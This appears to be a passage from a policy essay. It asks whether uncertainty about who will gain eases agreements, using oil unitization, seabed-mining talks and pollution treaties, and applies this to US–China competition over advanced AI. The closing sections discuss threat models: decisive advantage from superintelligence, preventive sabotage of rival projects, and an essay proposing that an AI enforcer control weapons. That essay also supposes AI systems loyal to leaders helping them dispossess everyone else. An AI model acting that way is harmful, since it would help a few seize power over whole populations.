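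The participants didn't have to reach an agreement, since each chose alone and anonymously for the whole group. They also all lived in the United Kingdom. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say they would like to see the experiment repeated in other cultures and with other uses of AI. They also say it is still unclear how to organise a fair process for choosing an AI's values.

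None of the participants owned the AI assistant, either. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing whether people choose differently when the system belongs to one of the parties from the start. That test would be closer to the situation of a government whose companies already have the best models, because such a government would know something about its position before choosing.

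## Were agreements easier to reach before anyone knew who would gain?

Records of how American oil companies bargained over shared oil fields are among the closest we have to a real test of whether agreement is easier before anyone knows who will gain. Some companies agreed how to share a field before anyone had drilled it, while others began talks when each already knew a good deal about what lay under its own land.

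### One reservoir, many owners

In the United States, oil usually belongs to whoever owns the land above it, and landowners lease drilling rights to companies. But oil moves underground, and under the rule of capture, a company owns whatever it pumps out. Each company therefore drills quickly to take its neighbours' oil before they take its own. This releases the pressure that pushes oil to the surface, and much of the oil then stays trapped for good.

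The remedy is unitization, in which the companies let one operator run the whole field and divide the net revenue. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites a trade estimate that early unitization could recover two to five times as much oil in some types of field. Yet by 1947, companies had fully unitized only 12 of more than 3,000 active American fields (Libecap, 2018, *Douglass C. North*).

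Companies struggle to agree on how to share the revenue. They have to fix the shares permanently when they sign, because the operator then closes some wells and pumps water or gas into others, and nobody can tell whose lease the oil came from. Before drilling, the leases look much alike, and companies can divide revenue by acreage. Once they drill, each company learns about its own part of the reservoir, and its engineers and private records give it more information than it can prove to the others. On the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped to delay agreement for nine years.

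Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, concluded from oil company records that unitization talks failed mainly because the parties had unequal information about lease values. Agreement took four to nine years on seven major Texas fields, and one of the resulting units covered only 30 per cent of its field.

A small example separates the effect of knowing from the effect of knowing privately. Two companies lease equal areas above one field. Each lease is equally likely to be rich or poor. If the companies compete, a rich lease is worth 80 to its owner and a poor one is worth 20. Running the field together would add a fifth to the total, and both companies are indifferent to risk.

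- Before drilling, each company expects 50 from competing and 60 from an even split, so both sign.
- If drilling shows everyone what both leases are worth, they can divide the revenue in proportion, and each gets a fifth more than it would by competing.
- If each company learns only about its own lease, one with a rich lease expects at most 78 from an even split and refuses it. The unit forms only when both leases are poor, which happens one time in four.

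In the last case, a company with a rich lease would join for a larger share, but a company with a poor lease has reason to claim that it deserves one too. Libecap and Wiggins find that the same problem blocks side payments to reluctant neighbours, because companies can't agree on the amount when every neighbour says its lease is better than it looks. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* reports laboratory bargaining modelled on these talks, where imperfect information also seems to undermine contracts.

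If private knowledge is the obstacle, agreement should become easier again once everybody knows the same things, and that is roughly what happened. As a field runs down, the companies' estimates converge, and Libecap and Wiggins observe that voluntary units typically form late in a field's life. By then the companies have lost much of what they could have gained.

### Signing before the drill

On federal land, companies could form a unit while they were still exploring, and a majority could decide to do so. They usually formed one within six months of identifying a promising formation. Oklahoma and Texas allowed units only on developed fields. In Oklahoma, operators with 63 per cent of the acreage could force the rest to join (the first law, in 1945, had required 85 per cent). Texas required everyone to consent. Because Wyoming is largely federal land, Libecap and Wiggins compare its share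 of oil from fully unitized fields with the shares in Oklahoma and Texas.

| | When companies could form units | Consent needed | 1948 | 1960 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Before drilling | Majority | 58% | 64% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63%, from 1951 | 9% | 24% | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Everyone | 0% | 7% | 20% |

Libecap and Wiggins estimate that, after adjusting for field size and depletion, Wyoming led Texas by 59 percentage points in 1975 and Oklahoma led Texas by 14. They attribute Wyoming's lead mainly to timing and say the federal talks took place "behind a veil of ignorance".

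Other differences besides timing may have mattered, though. The federal government owned the land and collected royalties, so it gained from efficient production. It rewarded units with longer leases and an exemption from the limit on how much land one company could hold. Its leases were also larger, which left fewer small companies to object. A comparison of three states can't separate all these influences. Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, also wasn't unitized until 1939, 22 years after its discovery, so part of Wyoming's high figure probably comes from a late agreement.

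Comparing fields within the federal system gives better evidence. On older federal fields that companies had developed before trying to unitize, talks dragged on and often broke down, as they did in Texas, even though the exemption from the acreage limit still applied. With the same landlord and a similar reward, companies found it easy to agree before drilling and hard afterwards. Older fields may have differed in other ways, but timing probably explains much of the difference.

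The contrast between Oklahoma and Texas is less encouraging for treaties. Companies in both states negotiated late, but only Oklahoma could override holdouts. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 51 per cent of the units lacked unanimous approval. Under Texas's rules, holdouts could have stopped every one of those units. Countries negotiating a treaty are in the same position as the Texas companies, because no one can override a country that holds out.

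Not knowing the geology also didn't make agreement easier where companies knew they had some other advantage. Texas let owners of small leases drill far more wells per acre than their larger neighbours, and a one-acre lot in the town of Kilgore had 27. These owners knew before any field was found that they would lose this advantage if revenue were divided by acreage. They opposed unitization and defeated every attempt to let a majority impose it. (*Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that the political strength of small companies explains only part of the difference between the two states' laws, and that patterns of land ownership also matter.) A government that already has the most chips or the best laboratories is in a similar position to these small owners.

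### What the early owners agreed to

The federal companies agreed to share revenue only among leases on proven land, in proportion to their acreage. The Bureau of Land Management, which supervised the units, determined which land was proven as drilling proceeded. A company whose land turned out to be dry got nothing. If a company thought the operator was neglecting its land, it could drill there itself and join if it found oil.

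So these agreements insured companies against having a poor part of the field, but not against having no part of it. Forethought asks much more of the United States and China, since the winner would give half of everything to a rival with nothing left to offer. The oil companies' example is better evidence for agreeing early on a rule than for agreeing early on equal shares.

The rule also has to leave the parties wanting the same thing afterwards. In most units, each company's share of the costs equals its share of the output, so they all gain from whatever is best for the field. Companies then rarely try to force a renegotiation, even when they are in a position to.

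Talks over Alaska's Prudhoe Bay field began in 1969, after the discovery, when the companies could already see that BP's leases lay mostly over oil and those of Exxon and ARCO mostly over gas. Nobody knew what the gas was worth, because no pipeline could carry it to market. After eight years the companies gave up on a single formula and signed separate formulas for oil and gas, under which BP had 51 per cent of the oil area and 14 per cent of the gas area. BP then wanted to pump gas products back underground to push out more oil, while ARCO wanted to sell them. BP even sought permission to build a pipeline solely to keep its oil apart from ARCO's gas liquids. Libecap attributes the field's decline from 1988 to the costs of this competition, not to a shortage of oil. *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) examines why voluntary unitization may fail to cure the waste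 in fields that hold both oil and gas.

An AI might divide its owners in the same way if some valued it for its economic output and others for its military use. Giving them separate shares in each use would make an agreement easier to sign, but would leave them quarrelling over what the system should do.

### A forecast that helped

Drilling made agreement harder because each company saw its own results but not its neighbours'. In the 1970s talks on deep-seabed mining, the parties shared a forecast, which seems to have helped them agree.

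Countries were then negotiating a United Nations convention on the law of the sea. Delegates had to decide what companies should pay for the right to mine metals from the ocean floor beyond any country's waters, and how to finance a new international body that would also mine there. Developing countries wanted substantial payments, and industrial countries warned that heavy charges would stop companies from mining at all. Nobody had yet run such a mine, so neither side could cite actual profits.

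A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model of a mine's costs and returns. Delegates could run rival schedules of charges through it and see what each would leave for the company and for the international body. It probably helped that the model came from a university rather than a delegation, and that delegates could test their own proposals on it. The bargaining, which Sebenius analyses in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), ended in a detailed agreement on both the charges and the financing. Sebenius had also shown, with Geanakoplos, how discussion can put an end to a bet. Here, discussing the evidence helped the delegates reach a deal, because they wanted to set a price and weren't betting on whose forecast was right.

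The model's forecast was also fairly harmless, because it estimated how much a mine could afford to pay, not which country would be stronger in ten years. No delegation learned from it that a rival would soon be able to dictate terms, so it gave nobody a reason to break off the talks early. The case is weak evidence about forecasts of who will gain power, but good evidence that rivals can accept a common model of a technology they are about to share.

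Despite the agreement on money, President Reagan announced in 1982 that the United States would not sign the convention, because it objected to the section on seabed mining. The dispute was largely about principle, especially what sort of international authority should control the seabed, and no model of a mine's profits could settle that. According to *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, some twelve years passed before informal talks appeared to have removed the obstacles to general membership. Kikugawa follows the negotiation from its 1980 draft through the American rejection to the new terms of 1994. The United States signed the new terms, but according to a report quoted in UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, it had ratified neither those terms nor the convention.

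The delegates of the 1970s worked out how to divide the profits from mining, but people still dispute whether mining should begin at all. Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) argue that international law requires a moratorium until people understand the environmental effects better.

### Treaties behind a veil of uncertainty

The political scientist Oran Young applied Brennan and Buchanan's veil of uncertainty to international regimes, the rules and institutions through which states manage a common problem. In a 1994 book, Young suggested that uncertainty can help states agree on the core of an environmental treaty. Young and Gail Osherenko had already examined the idea in 1993 through case studies of Arctic agreements. Such studies can establish whether negotiators were unsure who would gain, but a handful of them can't show how much the uncertainty contributed, because the cases also differ in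 their leaders, timing and stakes.

Helm (1998), in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, applies the idea to acid rain, which pollution from one country can cause in others. Governments negotiating over it understood the ecology poorly and had only a rough idea of what they stood to gain or lose. Helm calls this model uncertainty and finds, in a simple two-country example, that it favours cooperation. If the countries deal with each other repeatedly, each can hold the other to the agreement by threatening to stop cooperating. This is a model of how acid rain talks might work, so it doesn't show that ignorance led to any actual treaty. Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, says Helm's analysis leaves unclear how the veil makes cooperation easier.

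Kolstad offers an answer. Two countries consider the pollution cuts that would be best for them jointly, and Kolstad measures the difficulty of agreeing by the smallest payment that would persuade a reluctant country to accept. Each country's benefit per unit of cuts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose cuts cost both the same. Before they learn their benefits, both expect to gain, so neither needs paying. Afterwards, by Kolstad's formulas, country i loses from the joint plan whenever

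θⱼ > √2 · θᵢ,

where θᵢ is its own benefit per unit and θⱼ is the other country's. One of the two is in that position 71 per cent of the time. Averaged over all cases, the payment needed comes to about 35 per cent of the joint gain.

Like Na and Shin's model, this makes early agreement attractive because payments are hard to arrange later. Kolstad accepts that easy payments, or terms that depended on what the countries learned, would remove most of the problem. Governments do sometimes compensate each other. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer includes money for developing countries, and Canada may have received generous terms for developing the Columbia River in return for helping to defend the United States.

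Kolstad reports historical evidence for the opposite view. The economist Richard Cooper studied a century of agreements on public health and concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while the benefits are uncertain and the costs are not. Cooper and Young may both be right. Cooper seems to mean doubt about whether a measure will work, which gives countries a reason to wait, while Young seems to mean doubt about who will benefit, which gives them a reason to sign early.

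### The talks that nobody recorded

| | What the parties knew | Side payments | Who enforced the terms | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal oil units formed before drilling | Nobody knew which leases held oil | Hardly needed | Courts and the Bureau of Land Management | Units ran for the life of the field |
| Developed Texas fields | Each company knew most about its own lease | Allowed, but companies couldn't agree on amounts | Courts, once companies had signed | Late or partial units |
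| Prudhoe Bay | Who held oil and who held gas, but not the value of the gas | Might have settled one dispute at a time | Courts, arbitrators and state agencies | Lasted, with at least seven major amendments by the late 1990s |
| Seabed terms of 1982 | Both sides had the same model of a mine's profits | Charges on mining and finance for the new body | Nobody could make a state join | States rewrote them in 1994 |

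All the agreements that lasted were enforceable in court. The oil cases therefore show how information affects signing, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a winner would keep its word if nobody could force it to.

Historical comparisons also tend to miss the failures. Suppose governments open fifty early negotiations, of which ten succeed, and twenty late ones, of which eight succeed. The early talks succeed 20 per cent of the time and the late ones 40 per cent, but a historian who starts from a list of treaties will find ten early agreements and eight late ones, and may conclude that starting early makes agreement easier. Historians are probably more likely to miss early failures, since a few officials can drop an idea before anyone has announced it. The oil figures largely avoid this problem because they count output from every producing field, including those whose owners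 never agreed, but nobody has a comparable list of the treaties that governments considered and abandoned.

Early agreements may also come easily because little seems to be at stake. Undrilled land might hold nothing of value, so a company that signs away part of its lease gives up little that it can count on. The states that signed the Antarctic Treaty didn't know what the continent's resources were worth. In both cases the parties were unsure who would gain and whether there was much to gain, and either doubt could explain why they signed. Only the first doubt can help governments agree on advanced AI, because most already expect the stakes to be very large.

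## How well can anyone now foresee whom advanced AI will empower?

If governments already expect the stakes of AI to be very large, the only uncertainty that can help them reach an early deal is about who will win. At the end of 2026, it is fairly clear that the United States has far more computing power than China, but much less clear which company will lead in a year's time or which country will be stronger once everybody is using AI.

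### The lead in chips

The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap using satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, identified the cooling equipment at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. From this they worked out how much power its servers could use, and from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that its capacity equals that of about 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, or eight times as much if the top of that range is right.

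The gap will probably last for some years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei is short of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia will by then get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei.

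American policy could change this quickly, though. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips would have the computing power of about 37 Horingers. The United States, which is more likely to lead, therefore has some control over how likely China is to catch up. It could offer chips as part of a deal, much as rising states once offered their rivals compensation.

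China's gap with the United States looks much smaller in data centre capacity than in chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. They also find that published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15, so anyone relying on a single estimate could have been badly wrong.

### Why chips do not settle it

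Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. In December, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The article is about how companies could tell when to slow down, but some of its figures bear on who can catch up. Kaplan thinks that progress in algorithms has driven most of the recent growth in models' ability, according to a detailed Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

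A training run of 10²⁶ operations is within China's reach. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about a third of that, so Horinger alone could perform 10²⁶ in about six weeks. But a company also needs computing power for experiments, for making training data and for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which is why Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The chip shortage probably limits how many ideas Chinese companies can test, and how many copies of a model they can run, more than it limits their ability to train a strong model.

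Methods also spread between rivals. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. An American official said that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, calling it just one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's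 models*.

If the official is right, the American lead is safer than it looks, because a follower that copies can stay close but has no obvious way to get ahead, and it can't copy a model that the leader never releases. If the Chinese developers are right, they could overtake by having better ideas. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and the odds of the Chinese developers overtaking depend a good deal on the answer.

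Who wins also depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to decide a contest between states, and people who follow AI disagree about that date by a decade or more. If it happens by 2028, the United States will probably still have its lead in chips. Huawei's main hope of matching Nvidia's chips is a way of stacking circuits vertically, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the first AI chip made this way until 2030. If the date is later, today's lead is a weaker guide to the winner.

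The order among American companies has already changed once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, tracks each company's best score on an index that combines many tests of ability. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and took the lead. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025 and then took the lead themselves. Anyone who extended the trends of early 2025 would have picked the wrong company.

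### Building it and gaining from it

Even if we could forecast perfectly who will build the strongest model, we would not know who will gain power from it. Fearon thought the military effects would depend on which state could reorganise its defence industry around the technology. The economic effects may similarly depend on which state can use AI throughout its industry. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation partly to make AI cheap enough to use throughout Chinese manufacturing. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how China's huge expansion of electricity supply could help it narrow the gap. A country with the second-best model in every factory might gain more than a country with the best model and fewer factories. So although the United States is the clear favourite to build the strongest system, it is less certain to gain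 the most from it.

If a joint project gave both countries the same model, the United States would give up its surest advantage, and their relative strength would depend on chips, factories and power stations. Compared with what each can expect from racing, China would gain more than the United States, and both governments can already see this. So they can know which of them the project would help more even if they are quite unsure who will be stronger in 2040.

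### Who has the best forecasts

Forecasters, human or AI, earn their reputations on questions that someone can check within months. Nobody can check a forecast of who will be stronger in 2040 until it is too late to help, so even an excellent record on short-term questions is only weak evidence that a forecaster can answer this one well.

Even narrower questions about AI have been hard to answer. According to 机器之心, outsiders generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic's models took to train. Better data doesn't always help, either. Companies forecast how strong a model will be using its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than its o3 model but a lower score on Anthropic's version of the ability index, 137 to o3's 149.

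The companies know much more than outsiders, but only about their own models. In the figures Kaplan released, Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4 on that index and OpenAI's best scored 176.4, but Anthropic also had an unreleased model that scored 186.3. That further 6.9-point advantage, hidden until December, was more than twice Anthropic's visible 3-point lead over OpenAI. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's as the public gets them, so the comparison somewhat favors Claude. OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model, and Anthropic doesn't know its score.

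The two companies' uncertainty comes from private information rather than shared ignorance, so adverse selection could keep them from agreeing. The two governments, by contrast, can both see that the odds favour the United States, although each may also know things about its own programmes that the other doesn't.

AI companies will disclose more about their work, but this disclosure has limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what happens there and proposes several measures that companies could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. However, when the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors.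 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. So even the people with the best information have considerable doubt. That doubt may not be enough to prevent conflict, since in the earlier example of preventive war, a forecast that was right two times in three was enough to cause a war.

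### A certain fifth or a chance of everything

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argued in 2025 that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power after superintelligence. For example, the United States and China could each promise that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should want this because a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources is worth more to them than a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

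Their example also works with uneven odds. Suppose China has a 20 per cent chance of winning everything, the United States has an 80 per cent chance, and each side's satisfaction grows with the square root of what it holds. China would then value its chance the same as a guaranteed 4 per cent, and the United States would value its chance the same as a guaranteed 64 per cent. That leaves 32 per cent to bargain over, so the American lead in chips need not rule out a deal. The two sides don't have to agree on the odds either. If the United States put its own chance at 90 per cent and China put its own at 40, they would need 81 and 16 per cent, which add up to 97, so a deal would still be just possible.

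Like any insurance, though, the deal needs parties that dislike risk. Otherwise they would gain nothing from it under the first pair of odds, and under the second they would demand 130 per cent between them. Someone must also enforce the promise, because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, the winner would no longer have any incentive to share. Some critics argue that two governments able to trust each other this much should instead agree not to build superintelligence until people know how to make it safe.

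MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same argument about power inside a country, where it may be more convincing. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to seize control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could use AI to do so, those people will have more reason to resist rules against it. Few citizens today expect to be among them, and courts and elections still exist to enforce the rules.

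### A pledge among companies

Companies could share the gains through a windfall clause, a promise to give a large part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack added such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which companies can go faster by taking less care.

In their standard example there are two companies, and the ability of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Each chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1, and the company with more ability left after subtracting its care wins. The winner's care is also the chance that there is no disaster. A disaster leaves both with nothing, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser gets 0.5 from its rival's safe win. If the leader is ahead by Δ, it takes care of

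s = Δ / 0.5,

up to a maximum of 1. If it took any more, its rival would rather cut corners and overtake it. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of avoiding disaster is 77 per cent and each company can expect 0.58.

If both companies pledge to give away the whole prize, winning no longer brings any advantage, so both take full care, and each gets whatever value it sees in the good causes. Before they know who is ahead, both prefer this as long as they value a dollar given away at 58 cents or more. This holds even if they don't dislike risk, because the gain comes from safety. In the model, companies also have a reason to sign in the most dangerous races, because they expect little from racing and so will accept a clause they like less.

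Bova and colleagues conclude that an early clause is credible because companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Their own formulas give that conclusion less support in this example. If a company values a donated dollar at 60 cents, the full pledge is worth 0.6 to it. Without the clause, a company with a lead of Δ gets 2Δ, up to 1, so it prefers to keep the clause only if its lead is 0.3 or less. With two companies, the leader wants to withdraw 72 per cent of the time. With ten, this falls to about 20 per cent because the two at the front are usually closer together.

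The companies could also sign or revise the clause after the news. A leader who is ahead by 0.25 can expect 0.5 without a clause and 0.6 with the full pledge. Pledging only 62.5 per cent would be enough to make the race safe, and the leader could then expect 0.75. Bova and colleagues find that late clauses are often easier to agree on for this reason. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already take full care, which gains nothing from any clause.

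The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody risks being the only one bound by it. Enforcing it against the winner is harder, and Bova and colleagues accept that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They also leave out the case where companies privately know their own strength, which is roughly the position of OpenAI and Anthropic now, because the size of a company's pledge would then partly reveal its strength.

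### One laboratory for two rivals

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want the United States and China to build advanced AI together. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) responded to a Chinese model that had just matched OpenAI's latest reasoning models. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) then set out a plan. Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because advanced AI, unlike missiles, would also cure diseases and create wealth. They also reject a mere promise to share models, since each country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

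One proposal would merge a leading company from each of two countries and give the new laboratory so much talent and money that nobody else could match it. The laboratory would make one basic model and adapt it separately for each country. The two governments would also divide the computing power for running the model roughly equally, because the same model is far less useful to a country that can run only a few copies.

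The plan doesn't depend on any particular odds of winning the race. It assumes that both governments care more about not being dominated than about dominating, and that losing might be fatal. A government that thought it was very likely to win would have to be extremely afraid of losing to accept the plan. If American computing power were ten times China's, an equal division would require the United States to hand over 45 per cent of what it had. Goldstein and Salib describe the only drawback of peace as "giving up a shot at ruling the world", which leaves out the loss of computing power.

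Enforcement depends on the laboratory staying ahead, which would make a secret national project pointless. The 2026 figures make that lead harder to believe in. Leading companies now keep private models well ahead of their public ones, and Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. If so, a state could hide a competitive training run in one large data centre, though it would have more trouble hiding all the experiments before it.

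### The argument that it ends in war

Goldstein and Salib also warn that a country that falls behind might attack while it still can. Oscar Delaney develops this idea in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, and thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. No treaty could then restrain it, so its rivals might prefer to fight first.

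The strength of this reason depends on what an attack would do. Suppose a rival sees a one-half chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and expects to lose everything if that happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the rival is indifferent to risk, it will attack only if it expects to be left with more than half of what it has now. A nuclear war would leave it with much less than that, but sabotage that stopped the project without provoking a war might leave it with nearly everything. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether sabotage would stay limited.

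A more hopeful view, discussed in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that the threat of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone, and that the safest course may be for it and its rival to advance slowly together under that threat. But a rival has to know when the leader is getting close. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what is running in it, so a rival might strike too late, or strike a project that was years from success. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

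Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that give a state reason to race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a state has reason to race, but its rival has reason to attack. Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. If it couldn't, both reasons would be weaker, because states would have less to gain by winning the race and less to fear from losing it.

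Delaney hopes for better ways of making promises believable, such as reliable lie detection or an AI that would refuse to help its own government disempower other countries. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay, goes further and suggests that, while the outcome of the competition is still uncertain, states could let their AI systems negotiate a permanent settlement and give control of weapons to an AI that enforces it. The systems might train this enforcer jointly and inspect each other's internal workings. They would need to verify only enough to make the deal better than the alternative. The proposal doesn't depend on the parties disliking risk, since avoiding a costly conflict is reason enough to settle.

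The essay accepts that one actor might gain a decisive advantage before anyone had built a trustworthy enforcer. It also accepts that leaders could divide the world between themselves and take everything from everyone else if the systems were loyal to them and not to their countries. One reader objected that the essay had skipped the obvious alternative, in which somebody attacks because the fear of not winning becomes intolerable as the stakes rise.
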